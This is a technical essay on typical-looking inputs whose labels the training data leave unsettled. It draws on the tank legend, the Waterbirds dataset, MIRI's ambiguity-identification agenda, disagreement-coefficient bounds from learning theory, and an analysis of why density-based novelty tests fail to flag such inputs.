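# Typical-looking inputs on which data-consistent hypotheses disagree

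## Two different questions: is the input unfamiliar, and is its answer settled?

In machine learning, a system learns a rule from labelled examples and applies it to new inputs. The examples are rarely enough to determine a single rule, so several rules can match every training label and still give different answers on a later input. That input can look ordinary, since every part of it may have appeared in training many times. Such inputs matter for AI safety because one proposed safeguard has a system decline to answer, and call a person, whenever an input looks unlike its training data. An ordinary-looking input does not trigger that safeguard, even when the examples don't settle its answer.

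The usual illustration is a story about tanks. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version, the US army photographed the same wood without tanks and with tanks half hidden behind the trees, and trained an early neural network to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The network did well, even on pictures from both sets that the researchers had held back from training, but it failed completely on a new batch. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the original pictures with tanks were taken in sunshine and those without were taken under cloud.

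This probably never happened. The Dreyfus text calls it a "legend" in the passage that *Detecting Tanks* quotes. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many tellings that disagree on the decade, the number of photographs, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and which set had the sun. Its best guess is that the story began at a conference in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, by his own later account, stood up after a talk on tank recognition and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right. The story kept changing. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, cites the Dreyfus text but has Soviet tanks in the sun and American tanks under cloud.

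The story is therefore worthless as evidence, but it is still a useful parable because its two rules are easy to see. One rule labels a picture "tank" when it contains a tank, and the other when it is bright. The rules agree on every training picture. They also agree on every held-back picture, since those came from the same two days, so an ordinary accuracy test cannot tell the rules apart.

### Rules that fit the same data

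A hypothesis is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input. Write h(x) for the answer that hypothesis h gives on input x, and let the training data be n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). A hypothesis is data-consistent in the exact sense if h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example. It is data-consistent up to error ε if it gets at most a share ε of the examples wrong, where ε is some small number fixed beforehand. Nobody considers every conceivable rule, only those in some class H, such as all the functions that one network design can express. The version space is the set of exactly consistent hypotheses in that class:

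V = {h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n}

The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of them differ:

D = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

Including hypotheses that are consistent only up to ε can enlarge this region but never shrinks it. The Rashomon set is closely related to the version space and contains the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best or reference model's. It is more practical when the data are messy and no model fits them exactly.

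*Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website that covered AI alignment, gives a toy example. A learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some concept and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The rules "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" all fit. All three answer yes on 11. On 9 the prime rule answers no and the other two answer yes, so 9 is in the disagreement region even though it lies among the numbers already seen. The entry also mentions the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which fits too and puts 11 in dispute. If the class of rules contains every such list, every unlabelled input is in dispute and the notion of a disagreement region is useless. So any claim about how large the region is (learning theory has a measure for this, the disagreement coefficient) is a claim about a particular class H.

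A novelty test is a rule that flags an input as unlike the training inputs, for example because its estimated density is low. In its plainest form such a test uses only the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and ignores their labels, whereas disagreement depends on the labels and on H. There is no reason to expect the two to coincide. Abstention means declining to answer or act, and passing the case to a person or a safe default; a system can abstain on novelty, on disagreement, or on both. With the tank rule and the brightness rule as the hypotheses, all four combinations are easy to fill:

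| | Hypotheses agree | Hypotheses disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A tank in the same wood in sunshine: both rules answer "tank" | A tank in the same wood under cloud: the tank rule answers "tank", the brightness rule "no tank" |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A tank on a sunlit beach: both rules answer "tank" | A tank in a city street at night: the tank rule answers "tank", the brightness rule "no tank" |

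Abstaining on the beach picture only wastes somebody's time. The two rules disagree on the night picture, but a novelty test has a fair chance of catching it. The tank under cloud is the harder case, because the rules disagree on it even though the wood, the tank and the clouds all appear in the training data. Such a picture is a conflict input, meaning that it lies in the disagreement region and the novelty test in use accepts it as typical. Whether an input meets this definition depends on the test, since a sharper test might flag a picture that a cruder one accepts.

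### Waterbirds

The essay on the tank legend also argues that a modern image network would be unlikely to make this exact mistake, because engineers commonly normalise brightness, train on randomly brightened and darkened copies, and usually start from a network already trained on a million varied pictures. That seems right for brightness, but the scenery behind an object is harder to remove as a cue, since a forest is still recognisable as a forest after someone flips or darkens the picture.

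For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs that came with pixel-level outlines and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. The water scenes show ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues report the total number of training pictures, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts for all four combinations of bird type and background.

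| Group | Training pictures | Share of the total | Answer of the rule "go by the background" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |

The bird is the core feature, the property the intended answer depends on. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the answer in the training data but does not determine it. The bottom two rows are the minority groups, a label *Just Train Twice* (2021) also uses. In these groups, the background points to the wrong answer. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so researchers have enough minority-group examples to measure accuracy on them.

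Researchers still use the set, which *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes as semi-synthetic. The birds and scenes are real, and the pairing is artificial. Having only composite pictures is useful for studying conflict inputs, because a gull in a bamboo forest shows no more signs of editing than a gull on a lake. But the designers chose the 95% correlation, so it doesn't indicate how often such correlations occur elsewhere.

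### A rare group and a new combination

Discussions of spurious features often don't distinguish data with rare exceptions to the spurious rule from data with none, though the two differ in what they can settle.

The published Waterbirds dataset includes a rare group of pictures that the background rule gets wrong. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training pictures (5.0%), so the rule counts as data-consistent only if ε is about 0.05 or larger. A network trained until it makes no training errors may still rely on the background, because the rule "go by the background, except on these 240 pictures" fits the training data exactly. That rule belongs to the version space of any class that contains it, and it gives the same answer as the plain background rule on a new picture.

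Sagawa and colleagues observed something close to this in 2019. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network that had already learned from other pictures, until it classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst (its worst-group accuracy) was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the rare exceptions barely affect it. A network that had memorised the exceptions and otherwise used only the background would score close to zero on new exceptions, so this one had evidently learned something about birds, though it still relied on the background.

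A strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every training picture, and it mostly failed to fit the exceptions. It classified 97.6% of the training pictures correctly on average, but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. On the test pictures, its worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. The same failure therefore also occurs when the network is only ε-consistent with the training data.

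In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose a reason why training favours the background when a rule about birds would fit too. They propose that models large enough to fit everything tend towards solutions that memorise few examples. If the core feature is noisy, a rule built on it leaves many hard examples to memorise, whereas a rule built on a clean spurious feature leaves only the minority groups. They tested this on 3,000 artificial data points, 90% of them in the majority groups. The variance of the noise was a hundred times larger in the core feature than in the spurious one. Very large models got about 55% of the worst group wrong, against 28.5% for the best small model. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise, greater size no longer hurt performance. Training gave extra weight to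 the minority groups, so neglect of small groups alone does not explain the result.

If we delete the 240 exceptions from Waterbirds, every waterbird in the remaining 4,555 pictures is on water and every landbird is on land. The background rule then fits exactly, with no exceptions to memorise. A gull in a forest is now a new combination, because the labelled data contain gulls and forests but never the two together. The tank story is the same kind of case. Taylor and colleagues want the classifier to recognise that its training set contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and to ask.

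The remedy depends on whether the training data include the exceptions. If they do, the exceptions are evidence for the right answer, and a better training method can use them. One such method, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2019, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With a strong penalty on large weights and a correction for small groups, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, but it required a group label for every training picture. Without the exceptions, there is no group left to weight, and no method can distinguish the bird rule from the background rule using the existing labels alone. Choosing between the rules then requires a new label or an assumption about which kind of rule is likelier.

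A single well-chosen label can rule out a hypothesis, as when a person labels a gull in a forest "waterbird" and so contradicts the plain background rule. But in the tank story, a learner that asks about pictures of middling brightness will only adjust the threshold of its brightness rule, and the person who answers may never find out that the questions are about brightness.

Whether a pairing appeared in the training data can also affect the result of a novelty test. Waterbirds on land are in the published training data, so there is some reason to expect a test that treats that data as ordinary to accept more of them. A pairing that never occurred may pass or fail, depending on whether the test responds to the parts or to their combination.

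### Where the question arose

The name "inductive ambiguity identification" comes from a 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation in Berkeley. Taylor and colleagues, also at MIRI, made it the first of the eight problems in their 2016 agenda, and Arbital also had an entry on it. The task is to train systems to notice when the training data leave the classification of a new input badly underdetermined, and then to consult a person. Taylor and colleagues want such systems to make no significant mistakes after an initial period, since a single one could be catastrophic. They discuss several existing approaches, including KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a system answers only where its remaining hypotheses agree.

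Conservative concepts, a separate item on the same list, exclude edge cases by staying close to the examples. Suppose a system has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two piles may also admit an absurdly tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to produce. A conservative concept would exclude it. In Arbital's burrito example, nobody can list every poison that a burrito must not contain, but if all the examples are free of poison, a narrow enough concept might exclude poisoned burritos without anyone having thought of them. The entry extends the idea to plans, where a system would flag any step unlike those in previously approved plans and ask the user to check it.

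Taylor distinguished the two problems in a talk for a general audience, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A classifier trained only on house cats and dogs has no way to infer whether a wild cat counts as a cat, so the wild cat is an ambiguous test example. A toxic sandwich that still satisfies the definition of a sandwich is an edge case. Conservatism is mostly about whether an input is familiar, while ambiguity identification is about whether the data determine its answer.

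The agenda suggests that one could connect the two questions by defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances. Conservatism would then depend on a solution to ambiguity. This definition doesn't imply that typical instances are unambiguous, and the tank under cloud is a counterexample. Taylor and colleagues blur the two questions when they say that their problem shares its underlying technical challenge with "robustness to distributional change", a problem from another 2016 agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One remedy for that problem is to detect novelty and then query a human. The challenge may well be the same for a tank in a city street at night, but a novelty detector helps much less when the tank is in the usual wood.

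### Abstention-only safety

Push the conservative proposal to its limit and the result is a claim worth stating exactly. Abstention-only safety means relying on abstention for unfamiliar inputs as the sole protection against harmful errors. The claim is that this is enough. Arbital does not make it: the entry offers conservatism as one component among others, and warns that strong optimisation might find dangerous instances even inside a conservative concept. The bare claim needs three premises:

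1. The novelty test flags every input that is unlike the training data, and does so before the system acts.
2. On inputs that are like the training data, the learned rule gives the intended answer, or errs only in ways that do no serious harm.
3. Abstaining is itself safe, because a person or a default takes over in time and does no serious harm either.

If all three hold, the system's errors cause no serious harm. To be useful, the system also needs adequate coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers instead of abstaining, because a system that always abstains satisfies the safety claim but is useless.

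Conflict inputs matter for the second premise. That premise holds if all data-consistent hypotheses agree on every typical input and both the learned rule and the true rule are among those hypotheses, because the two rules then give the same answer on every typical input. The assumption that the true rule is among the hypotheses under consideration is called realizability. If some typical inputs lie in the disagreement region, this argument doesn't cover them, and the premise needs another justification, either that training happens to favour the intended rule or that mistakes on those inputs do little harm.

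## How much of the ordinary data can be in dispute: results from learning theory

The second premise of abstention-only safety would rarely be in doubt if the disagreement region contained only a small fraction of ordinary inputs. According to bounds from learning theory, the region can contain a small fraction of them or nearly all of them, depending on the hypothesis class, even when every hypothesis consistent with the data is very accurate.

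Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let the mass of a set of inputs be the probability that a new input falls in it. Assume for now that the training examples are drawn independently from P, that later inputs also come from P, and that realizability holds, meaning that some hypothesis h* in H always gives the true answer. The error of a hypothesis is then the mass of the inputs on which it differs from h*.

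### From two hypotheses to all of them

If two hypotheses each err on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most a fraction ε + ε = 2ε of them. They agree wherever both are correct, so they can disagree only where at least one errs.

Enough training data makes ε small. A hypothesis with error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). If H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any such hypothesis fits all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). For a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this bound is 5% when ε ≈ 0.17%. So with 95% confidence, every hypothesis in the version space errs on at most 0.17% of ordinary inputs, and no two of them differ on more than 0.34%. Infinite classes have a similar guarantee, with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class is, in place of the logarithm of |H|. *Refined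 Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) traces this guarantee back to the 1970s.

The 2ε bound limits how often any two of these hypotheses disagree, but the disagreement region includes every input on which at least one pair disagrees. The region stays near 0.34% if all the pairs disagree on the same inputs, but it grows if different pairs disagree on different inputs, and the 2ε bound doesn't limit its total size.

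### The disagreement coefficient

Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this adding-up in 2007, the disagreement coefficient θ. For any set S of hypotheses, write D(S) for the inputs on which at least two members of S differ, so that the disagreement region is D(V). Let B(h*, r), the ball of radius r around the truth, contain every hypothesis in H that differs from h* on a mass of at most r. The definition in Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, then amounts to this:

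θ = the supremum, over all r > 0, of P(D(B(h*, r))) / r

The bound follows at once. Since no ratio exceeds θ, the ball of radius r has a disagreement region of mass at most θr. If every data-consistent hypothesis errs on at most ε, they all lie in the ball of radius ε, and therefore

P(D(V)) ≤ θε

When θε reaches 1 the bound is empty, because no mass exceeds 1 anyway.

The coefficient comes from active learning, where a system chooses which inputs a person should label. In the oldest method, known as CAL after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), the learner requests a label for an input only when two hypotheses that fit the labels so far disagree on it. It therefore requests labels at a rate equal to the mass of the disagreement region. Researchers have since used θ elsewhere, for instance in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), where a larger value means that a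 harder learning problem remains.

Thresholds are the most favourable case. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true answer is "yes" from some point z upwards. A rival that differs from the truth on a mass of at most r has its threshold within r of z. Since every rival errs only next to z, all the rivals together dispute only the band from z − r to z + r, which has mass 2r, so θ = 2.

The result is different for intervals, where the answer is "yes" between a and b and "no" elsewhere. As long as r is smaller than the width b − a, a rival must have its two ends near the true ones, and the disputed mass is at most 4r. Once r reaches the width, the ball also contains tiny intervals anywhere on the line, because such a rule misses the true interval but gets almost nothing else wrong. Every input is then in dispute, so θ is the larger of 4 and 1/(b − a). For a true interval that covers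 a thousandth of the line, θ is 1,000.

For linear separators, the share of inputs in dispute can grow with dimension. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and each hypothesis divides the sphere with a flat boundary through the centre. Hanneke puts θ between (π/4)√d and π√d. A rival that errs on a share r of the inputs has a boundary tilted by an angle of πr from the true one. Rivals can tilt in every direction, so every input within that angle of the true boundary is in dispute. In high dimension, most of the sphere's surface lies close to any such boundary. The last row of the table gives the disputed mass in 10,000 dimensions, calculated with the normal approximation; the other rows follow from the formulas above.

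| Hypotheses and inputs | θ | Mass in dispute among all hypotheses that err on at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 2 | 0.2% |
| Intervals, the true one covering half the line | 4 | 0.4% |
| Intervals, the true one covering 0.1% of the line | 1,000 | 100% |
| Linear separators in 10,000 dimensions | 79 to 314 | about 25% |

The worst case for intervals is an interval of zero width, where the true answer is "no" everywhere. Hanneke (2011) shows in *Activized Learning* that the ratio is 1/r at every radius r, so θ is infinite. However small the permitted error, a narrow interval could still lie anywhere. A learner that returns "always no" is exactly right, but it cannot verify this with any finite number of labels. Someone who has seen many harmless inputs and wants to conclude that no harmful ones exist is in much the same position.

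### One rival for every cell

In the pure form of the bad case, the data fall into N equally likely cells. For each cell, there is a rival to the true rule that gives the wrong answer in that cell and the right answer everywhere else. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (Hira, Kau and Sorrell, 2024) uses this example to explain θ. Each rival differs from the true rule on only 1/N of the data, but every input has some rival that gets it wrong. The ratio at radius 1/N is therefore 1 divided by 1/N, and θ = N.

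The learner now draws n labelled examples. A label in a cell eliminates only that cell's rival. A given cell remains unlabelled after n draws with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which is also the expected mass still in dispute. With N = 1,000, this is about 37% after 1,000 draws and 5% after 3,000. The expected number of unlabelled cells falls to one only after about 6,900 draws. Throughout, every surviving rival is 99.9% accurate, and any two of them differ on exactly 0.2% of inputs, the most that the 2ε bound allows.

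The 37% is the share of ordinary inputs on which the surviving rules disagree, not an error rate. A system that adopts one of these rules errs in at most one cell, or 0.1% of ordinary inputs, but nobody can tell from the data which of the roughly 370 unlabelled cells it is. A system that answers only where all surviving rules agree (perfect selective classification) would never err here, but it would decline more than a third of ordinary inputs to avoid an error rate of at most one in a thousand. Since all cells are equally likely, an input's probability does not indicate whether its answer is unsettled.

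This class is partly artificial, but the same pattern appears inside quite ordinary ones. The star number of a class is the largest N for which there are N inputs, a central hypothesis and N rivals, such that each rival differs from the central hypothesis on exactly one of those inputs, and no two rivals differ on the same one. (*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) also defines it for one fixed central hypothesis.) Thresholds have star number 2, because a rival can differ on a single input only if that input is the nearest one on its side of the boundary. Intervals have an infinite star number, because a narrow interval can pick out any single input. In *Refined Error Bounds*, Hanneke proves that with probability 1 − δ the disputed mass after n draws is at most a constant times (star number + log(1/δ))/n, whatever the distribution. The star number is also the largest value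 that θ can reach over all distributions and target rules. If the star number is finite, the bound on the disputed mass shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but a star number in the billions makes the bound weak unless n is much larger.

Linear rules in three dimensions can also reproduce the cells. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, places N clusters of inputs along the curve (t, t², 1). For each cluster, some plane through the origin separates it from all the others. A learner that may only ask about inputs it has sampled needs at least N/2 labels to reach an error of 1/(4N) with probability 3/4, even if it knows the distribution exactly. A learner that may make up its own inputs needs at most 1 + log₂N labels, rounded up. For N = 1,000, that is 500 labels against 11. The made-up inputs lie off the curve, where one answer can rule out half of the remaining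 candidate rules, so the learner can run a binary search. The distribution can even have a smooth, symmetric density. The number of labels needed to settle a dispute therefore depends a good deal on whether the learner may ask about inputs that don't occur naturally.

### A rare group that the sample may have missed

Often the concern is one particular group of inputs on which two hypotheses differ, such as gulls in forests. If the group makes up a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that n independent draws contain no member of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the sample contains one member on average, and the chance that it contains none is again 37%.

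The same formula also gives a limit on what a clean sample can show. If n examples contain no member of the group, shares p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 5% are implausible. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so with 95% confidence the share is below about 3/n. If a million examples include no gull in a forest, the share could still be three in a million, and a system that makes 100 million decisions would then encounter about 300 such cases. The sample is also consistent with there being none.

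The interval example in *Activized Learning* contains the same calculation. The learner uses the first half of its labels to wait for one "yes" example. If the true interval has mass w, (1/w) ln(1/δ) labels are enough to see one with probability 1 − δ, or about 3,000 labels for w = 0.1% and δ = 5%. Before that first example, only the group itself, with mass p, is in dispute if someone has already named it. If nobody knows where the "yes" inputs lie, the interval could sit in any gap between the labelled points, so the whole line is in dispute and a CAL learner asks about every input it meets. After its first "yes" example, the disputed region shrinks quickly towards the two ends of the interval.

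The 3/n limit applies to a single group chosen in advance, not to the combined share of many groups. Suppose a thousand rare groups each have a share of one in a million. A sample of a million examples misses each group with probability 37%, so about 368 groups are missing, with a combined share of 0.037%. In 100 million decisions, about 36,800 inputs would come from the missing groups, compared with the limit of 300 for a single group.

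The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts a number on this total without a list of the missing groups. Count the groups that occur exactly once in the sample, and divide by n:

estimated unseen mass = (number of groups seen exactly once) / n

This works because an example whose group occurs only once in the sample would have been a surprise if it had been drawn after all the others. The share of such examples in the sample therefore estimates how often the next draw will be a surprise. If group i has share pᵢ, the expected unseen mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all groups, and the expected value of the estimate is almost equal, at the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. In the example with a thousand rare groups, about 368 of them occur exactly once, and 368 divided by a million is 0.037%, which matches the expected unseen mass.

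The estimate depends, however, on how the groups are defined. If the Waterbirds training pictures are grouped by bird type and background, the smallest group has 56 members, so no group occurs just once and the estimate is zero. If each picture is its own group, every group occurs once and the estimate is 100%. Grouping by species and type of scenery would give something in between. The disagreement region similarly depends on H, and there is no neutral way to choose either H or the groups.

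Treating every unseen input as disputed also overestimates the dispute. With thresholds, most unseen inputs have a settled answer because they lie far from the boundary. Underestimating the dispute is more dangerous. Unseen mass is an upper bound on disputed mass only if every data-consistent hypothesis gives one answer throughout each group, since one correct label then settles the group. Flexible models can give different answers within a group, so a group can appear in the training data and remain in dispute. For example, the Waterbirds network that fitted every exception still failed on many new ones. These calculations are probably too optimistic for such models.

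### Decision trees, heavy tails and neural networks

Thresholds and intervals are toy examples, and for a long time θ was largely unknown for models that people actually use. One such model is the decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of tests on its features. Earlier work had shown that θ is finite for decision trees when the inputs are continuous and evenly spread, but not how large it is. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bound. For m data points and trees of height k, θ is at most of the order (ln m)ᵏ. The proof requires that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice, and that the data fill a regular grid.

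The bound grows slowly asymptotically, but it can still be large for a million data points, where ln m is about 13.8. Ignoring constants, (ln m)ᵏ is then about 2,600 for height 3 and about 500,000 for height 5. θ can never exceed a million on a million equally weighted points, so the bound hardly restricts it at height 5. The true value may be much lower, because the corresponding lower bound has one fewer power of the logarithm and a very small constant.

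Both conditions are necessary, and the counterexamples are versions of the N cells. If a path may test a feature twice, it can test whether the feature is at least c and at most c, which isolates one slice of the data. Suppose the true answer is "no" everywhere on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points. For each row, there is a tree that predicts "yes" only in that row. Each tree is wrong on 0.1% of the points, but across all the trees, every point on the grid is in dispute. Ordinary tree-learning software permits repeated tests, so this situation is normal in practice.

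If each path tests every feature at most once but the data lie on a diagonal, so that all features are equal at each point, a tree can isolate a single point by using one feature as a lower bound and another as an upper bound. θ then equals the number of points. Redundant features thus undo the effect of the ban on repeated tests. Real data contain many strongly correlated features, so the favourable grid case seems to be the exception.

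For linear separators the open issue was which distributions keep θ small. Sharma answers it for a broad family with an adjustable tail, in d ≥ 3 dimensions, with data standardised to mean zero and all boundaries running through the mean. An index s describes the tails: s = 0 covers the normal distribution and others with light tails, and more negative values allow heavier ones. Here the supremum runs only over radii above ε, and the results give its worst case within each class:

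| Tail index s | Worst-case θ down to radius ε |
|---|---|
| above −1/(d + 1) | at most of order log(1/ε) |
| from −1/(d + 1) down to, but not including, −1/d | of order (1/ε)^((d−2)/d), up to a constant |
| −1/d or below | of order 1/ε |

In ten dimensions the middle row gives a disputed mass of about ε^0.2, which for ε = 0.1% is roughly 25%, constants aside.

The jump from the top row to the middle one comes from a few extreme inputs. A tail of vanishing probability can pull the mean away from the bulk of the data without changing the bulk. Boundaries through the mean can then cut thin caps off the bulk. Each cap holds little mass, but together the caps from all sides cover the bulk's whole outer layer, which in high dimension contains much of its volume. If the distribution is symmetric, the mean cannot move in this way, and θ stays logarithmic for all s above −1/d. In practice, whether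 θ is small can depend on inputs too rare to appear in a sample of any size fixed beforehand, so one cannot determine it from the sample.

Very little is known about θ for neural networks. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives conditions on the data and on the set of networks under which θ stays below a constant, and leaves a fuller investigation to future work. The set has to exclude networks whose predictions are clearly far from the true label probabilities. That condition is reasonable for a proof, but it assumes some of what a user wants to find out. No value of θ from this literature applies to large networks as engineers train them today, so the rate of conflict in those networks has to be measured.

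### When the assumptions fail

The results so far assume realizability. Without it, even the best hypothesis in H errs on a share ν of inputs, because some labels are wrong or because H is too narrow. A learner can no longer discard a hypothesis for one mistake, so it has to keep all those that are nearly as good as the best. A hypothesis whose error is at most ν + ε can differ from the best one on a mass of up to 2ν + ε, so the bound on the disputed mass becomes θ(2ν + ε). More data reduce ε but not ν, so with thresholds and ν = 5%, the bound never falls below 20%. The A² algorithm, a version of CAL that tolerates noise, has a similar limit. As Hira and colleagues present it, A² stops eliminating hypotheses once the disputed mass is below 8θν. If H is too narrow, the surviving hypotheses may also all be wrong on an input where they agree.

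The other large assumption is that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a disputed group makes up a share p of the training distribution and a share q of the inputs in use, while the inputs within the group look the same as before. The rate of disputed inputs from this group is then multiplied by q/p. If the group goes from three inputs in a million to three in ten thousand, the 300 cases in 100 million decisions become 30,000. If a rule errs throughout the group, its errors there grow by the same factor.

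A novelty test that compares each input with the training data has no basis for detecting this change, because each gull in a forest is as familiar as before and there are only more of them. Tracking the mix of inputs over time might reveal it. The Waterbirds benchmark includes such a shift, since the background rule is wrong on 5% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures.

A moderate shift in the inputs can raise the disagreement coefficient only by a limited factor. Suppose that every set of inputs has, in use, between λ and 1/λ times its training mass, for some λ between 0 and 1. A lemma in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* then bounds the coefficient in use by θ/λ², where θ is the coefficient in training. One factor of 1/λ arises because the disputed region can gain mass. The other arises because a hypothesis that errs on a share r of inputs in use may have erred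 on as much as r/λ in training, so the relevant ball of hypotheses is larger. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove a similar quadratic limit for data points with unequal weights. A tenfold shift, as in Waterbirds, can therefore raise the coefficient up to a hundredfold.

If a group is absent from the training distribution, no λ above zero satisfies the condition, so the lemma does not apply. This happens in Waterbirds if its 240 exceptions are removed. The bird rule and the background rule then never differ on the training distribution, so the distance between them is zero and they contribute nothing to the disputed mass, whatever θ is. If each kind of bird instead appears equally often on both backgrounds, the same two rules disagree on half of all inputs.

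## Why density-based novelty tests let these inputs through

A plain novelty test uses neither the labels nor the hypotheses, so it catches a disputed input only if whatever puts the answer in doubt also makes the input rare enough for the test to detect.

### How a density test works

An engineer builds a density test in three steps:

1. Fit a density p(x) to the training inputs, that is, a function that is high where inputs are crowded and low where they are sparse.
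2. Compute p(x) for some ordinary inputs that the fit did not use, and choose a threshold t so that 95% of them have p(x) ≥ t.
3. Flag every new input with p(x) < t and accept the rest.

By construction, the test flags 5% of ordinary inputs. It can also err by accepting foreign ones. The usual measure of this second error is FPR95, the share of foreign inputs that a test accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Lower is better, and a test that flags inputs at random scores 95%.

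Distance tests replace the density with a distance from the training data. The simplest use the distance to the nearest training inputs. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, take as their standard example:

distance(x) = the minimum over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

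Here φ(x) is a list of numbers, called features, that a trained network computes from the input x. μ_c is the average of these features over class c, and Σ is their covariance, so the formula measures distance in units of the data's spread.

Relabelling half of the training pictures would leave the input density p(x) unchanged, but it could completely change the region where data-consistent hypotheses disagree. The Mahalanobis test uses labels to compute the class averages, but it doesn't compare the predictions of these hypotheses either.

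### A worked example with an exact density

Suppose every input has a core feature and a spurious feature. Each takes the value −3 or +3, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the intended answer is the sign of the core feature. The two features agree in 95% of cases, so the inputs form four well-separated clusters. Two majority clusters contain 47.5% of the inputs each, and two minority clusters contain 2.5% each. A hypothesis that uses the sign of the spurious feature is wrong on about 5% of inputs, so it is data-consistent for an ε slightly above that. It disagrees with the hypothesis that uses the core feature on practically every minority input. Assume the novelty test uses the true density, so that a poor fit cannot explain any failure. The figures below are calculated for this illustration and do not come from a published experiment.

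At distance r from the centre of a cluster that holds a share w of the inputs, the log-density is ln w − r²/2, plus a constant. A minority input therefore scores lower than a majority input at the same distance from its own centre, by ln(0.475/0.025) = ln 19 ≈ 2.9. In two dimensions, r²/2 exceeds a value u with probability e^(−u). If the threshold flags majority inputs with r²/2 above u, it flags minority inputs with r²/2 above u − ln 19, which is 19 times as likely. The two groups together must produce a flag rate of 5%:

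0.95 · e^(−u) + 0.05 · 19 · e^(−u) = 0.05

So the test flags e^(−u) = 2.6% of the majority and 50% of the minority. This difference is a real signal, but the half of the minority that the test accepts already consists of conflict inputs.

If every input also has 1,000 coordinates of pure Gaussian noise, each with standard deviation 1, the penalty for rarity is still 2.9. But r² now adds up 1,002 squared noise terms, so the standard deviation of r²/2 is √(1,002/2) ≈ 22. The minority's scores are then on average only 0.13 standard deviations below the majority's, and the test flags about 6.4% of the minority.

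| Irrelevant coordinates | Standard deviation of log-density within a cluster | Share of minority flagged | Share of majority flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Real photographs contain many more than 1,000 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the rows don't translate directly into image sizes. The same mechanism should still apply, because ordinary photographs also vary in many other ways, and that variation can mask a fixed penalty for rarity.

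Even a test that uses the exact density can miss a new combination of familiar parts. If we delete the minority clusters from the training data, the two-dimensional test flags more than 99.9% of minority inputs, because the nearest cluster centre is now six standard deviations away. With the 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, it flags only about 16%, because deleting the cluster lowers a minority input's log-density by about 15 units on average, which is less than one standard deviation of the ordinary variation in log-density. If the neighbouring centres were ten standard deviations apart instead of six, this higher-dimensional test would flag about 61%.

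### High density is not the same as typical

In high dimensions, the point of highest density is an unusual input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019). Its density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. A density test therefore accepts a point at the mean, even though almost no samples fall near it.

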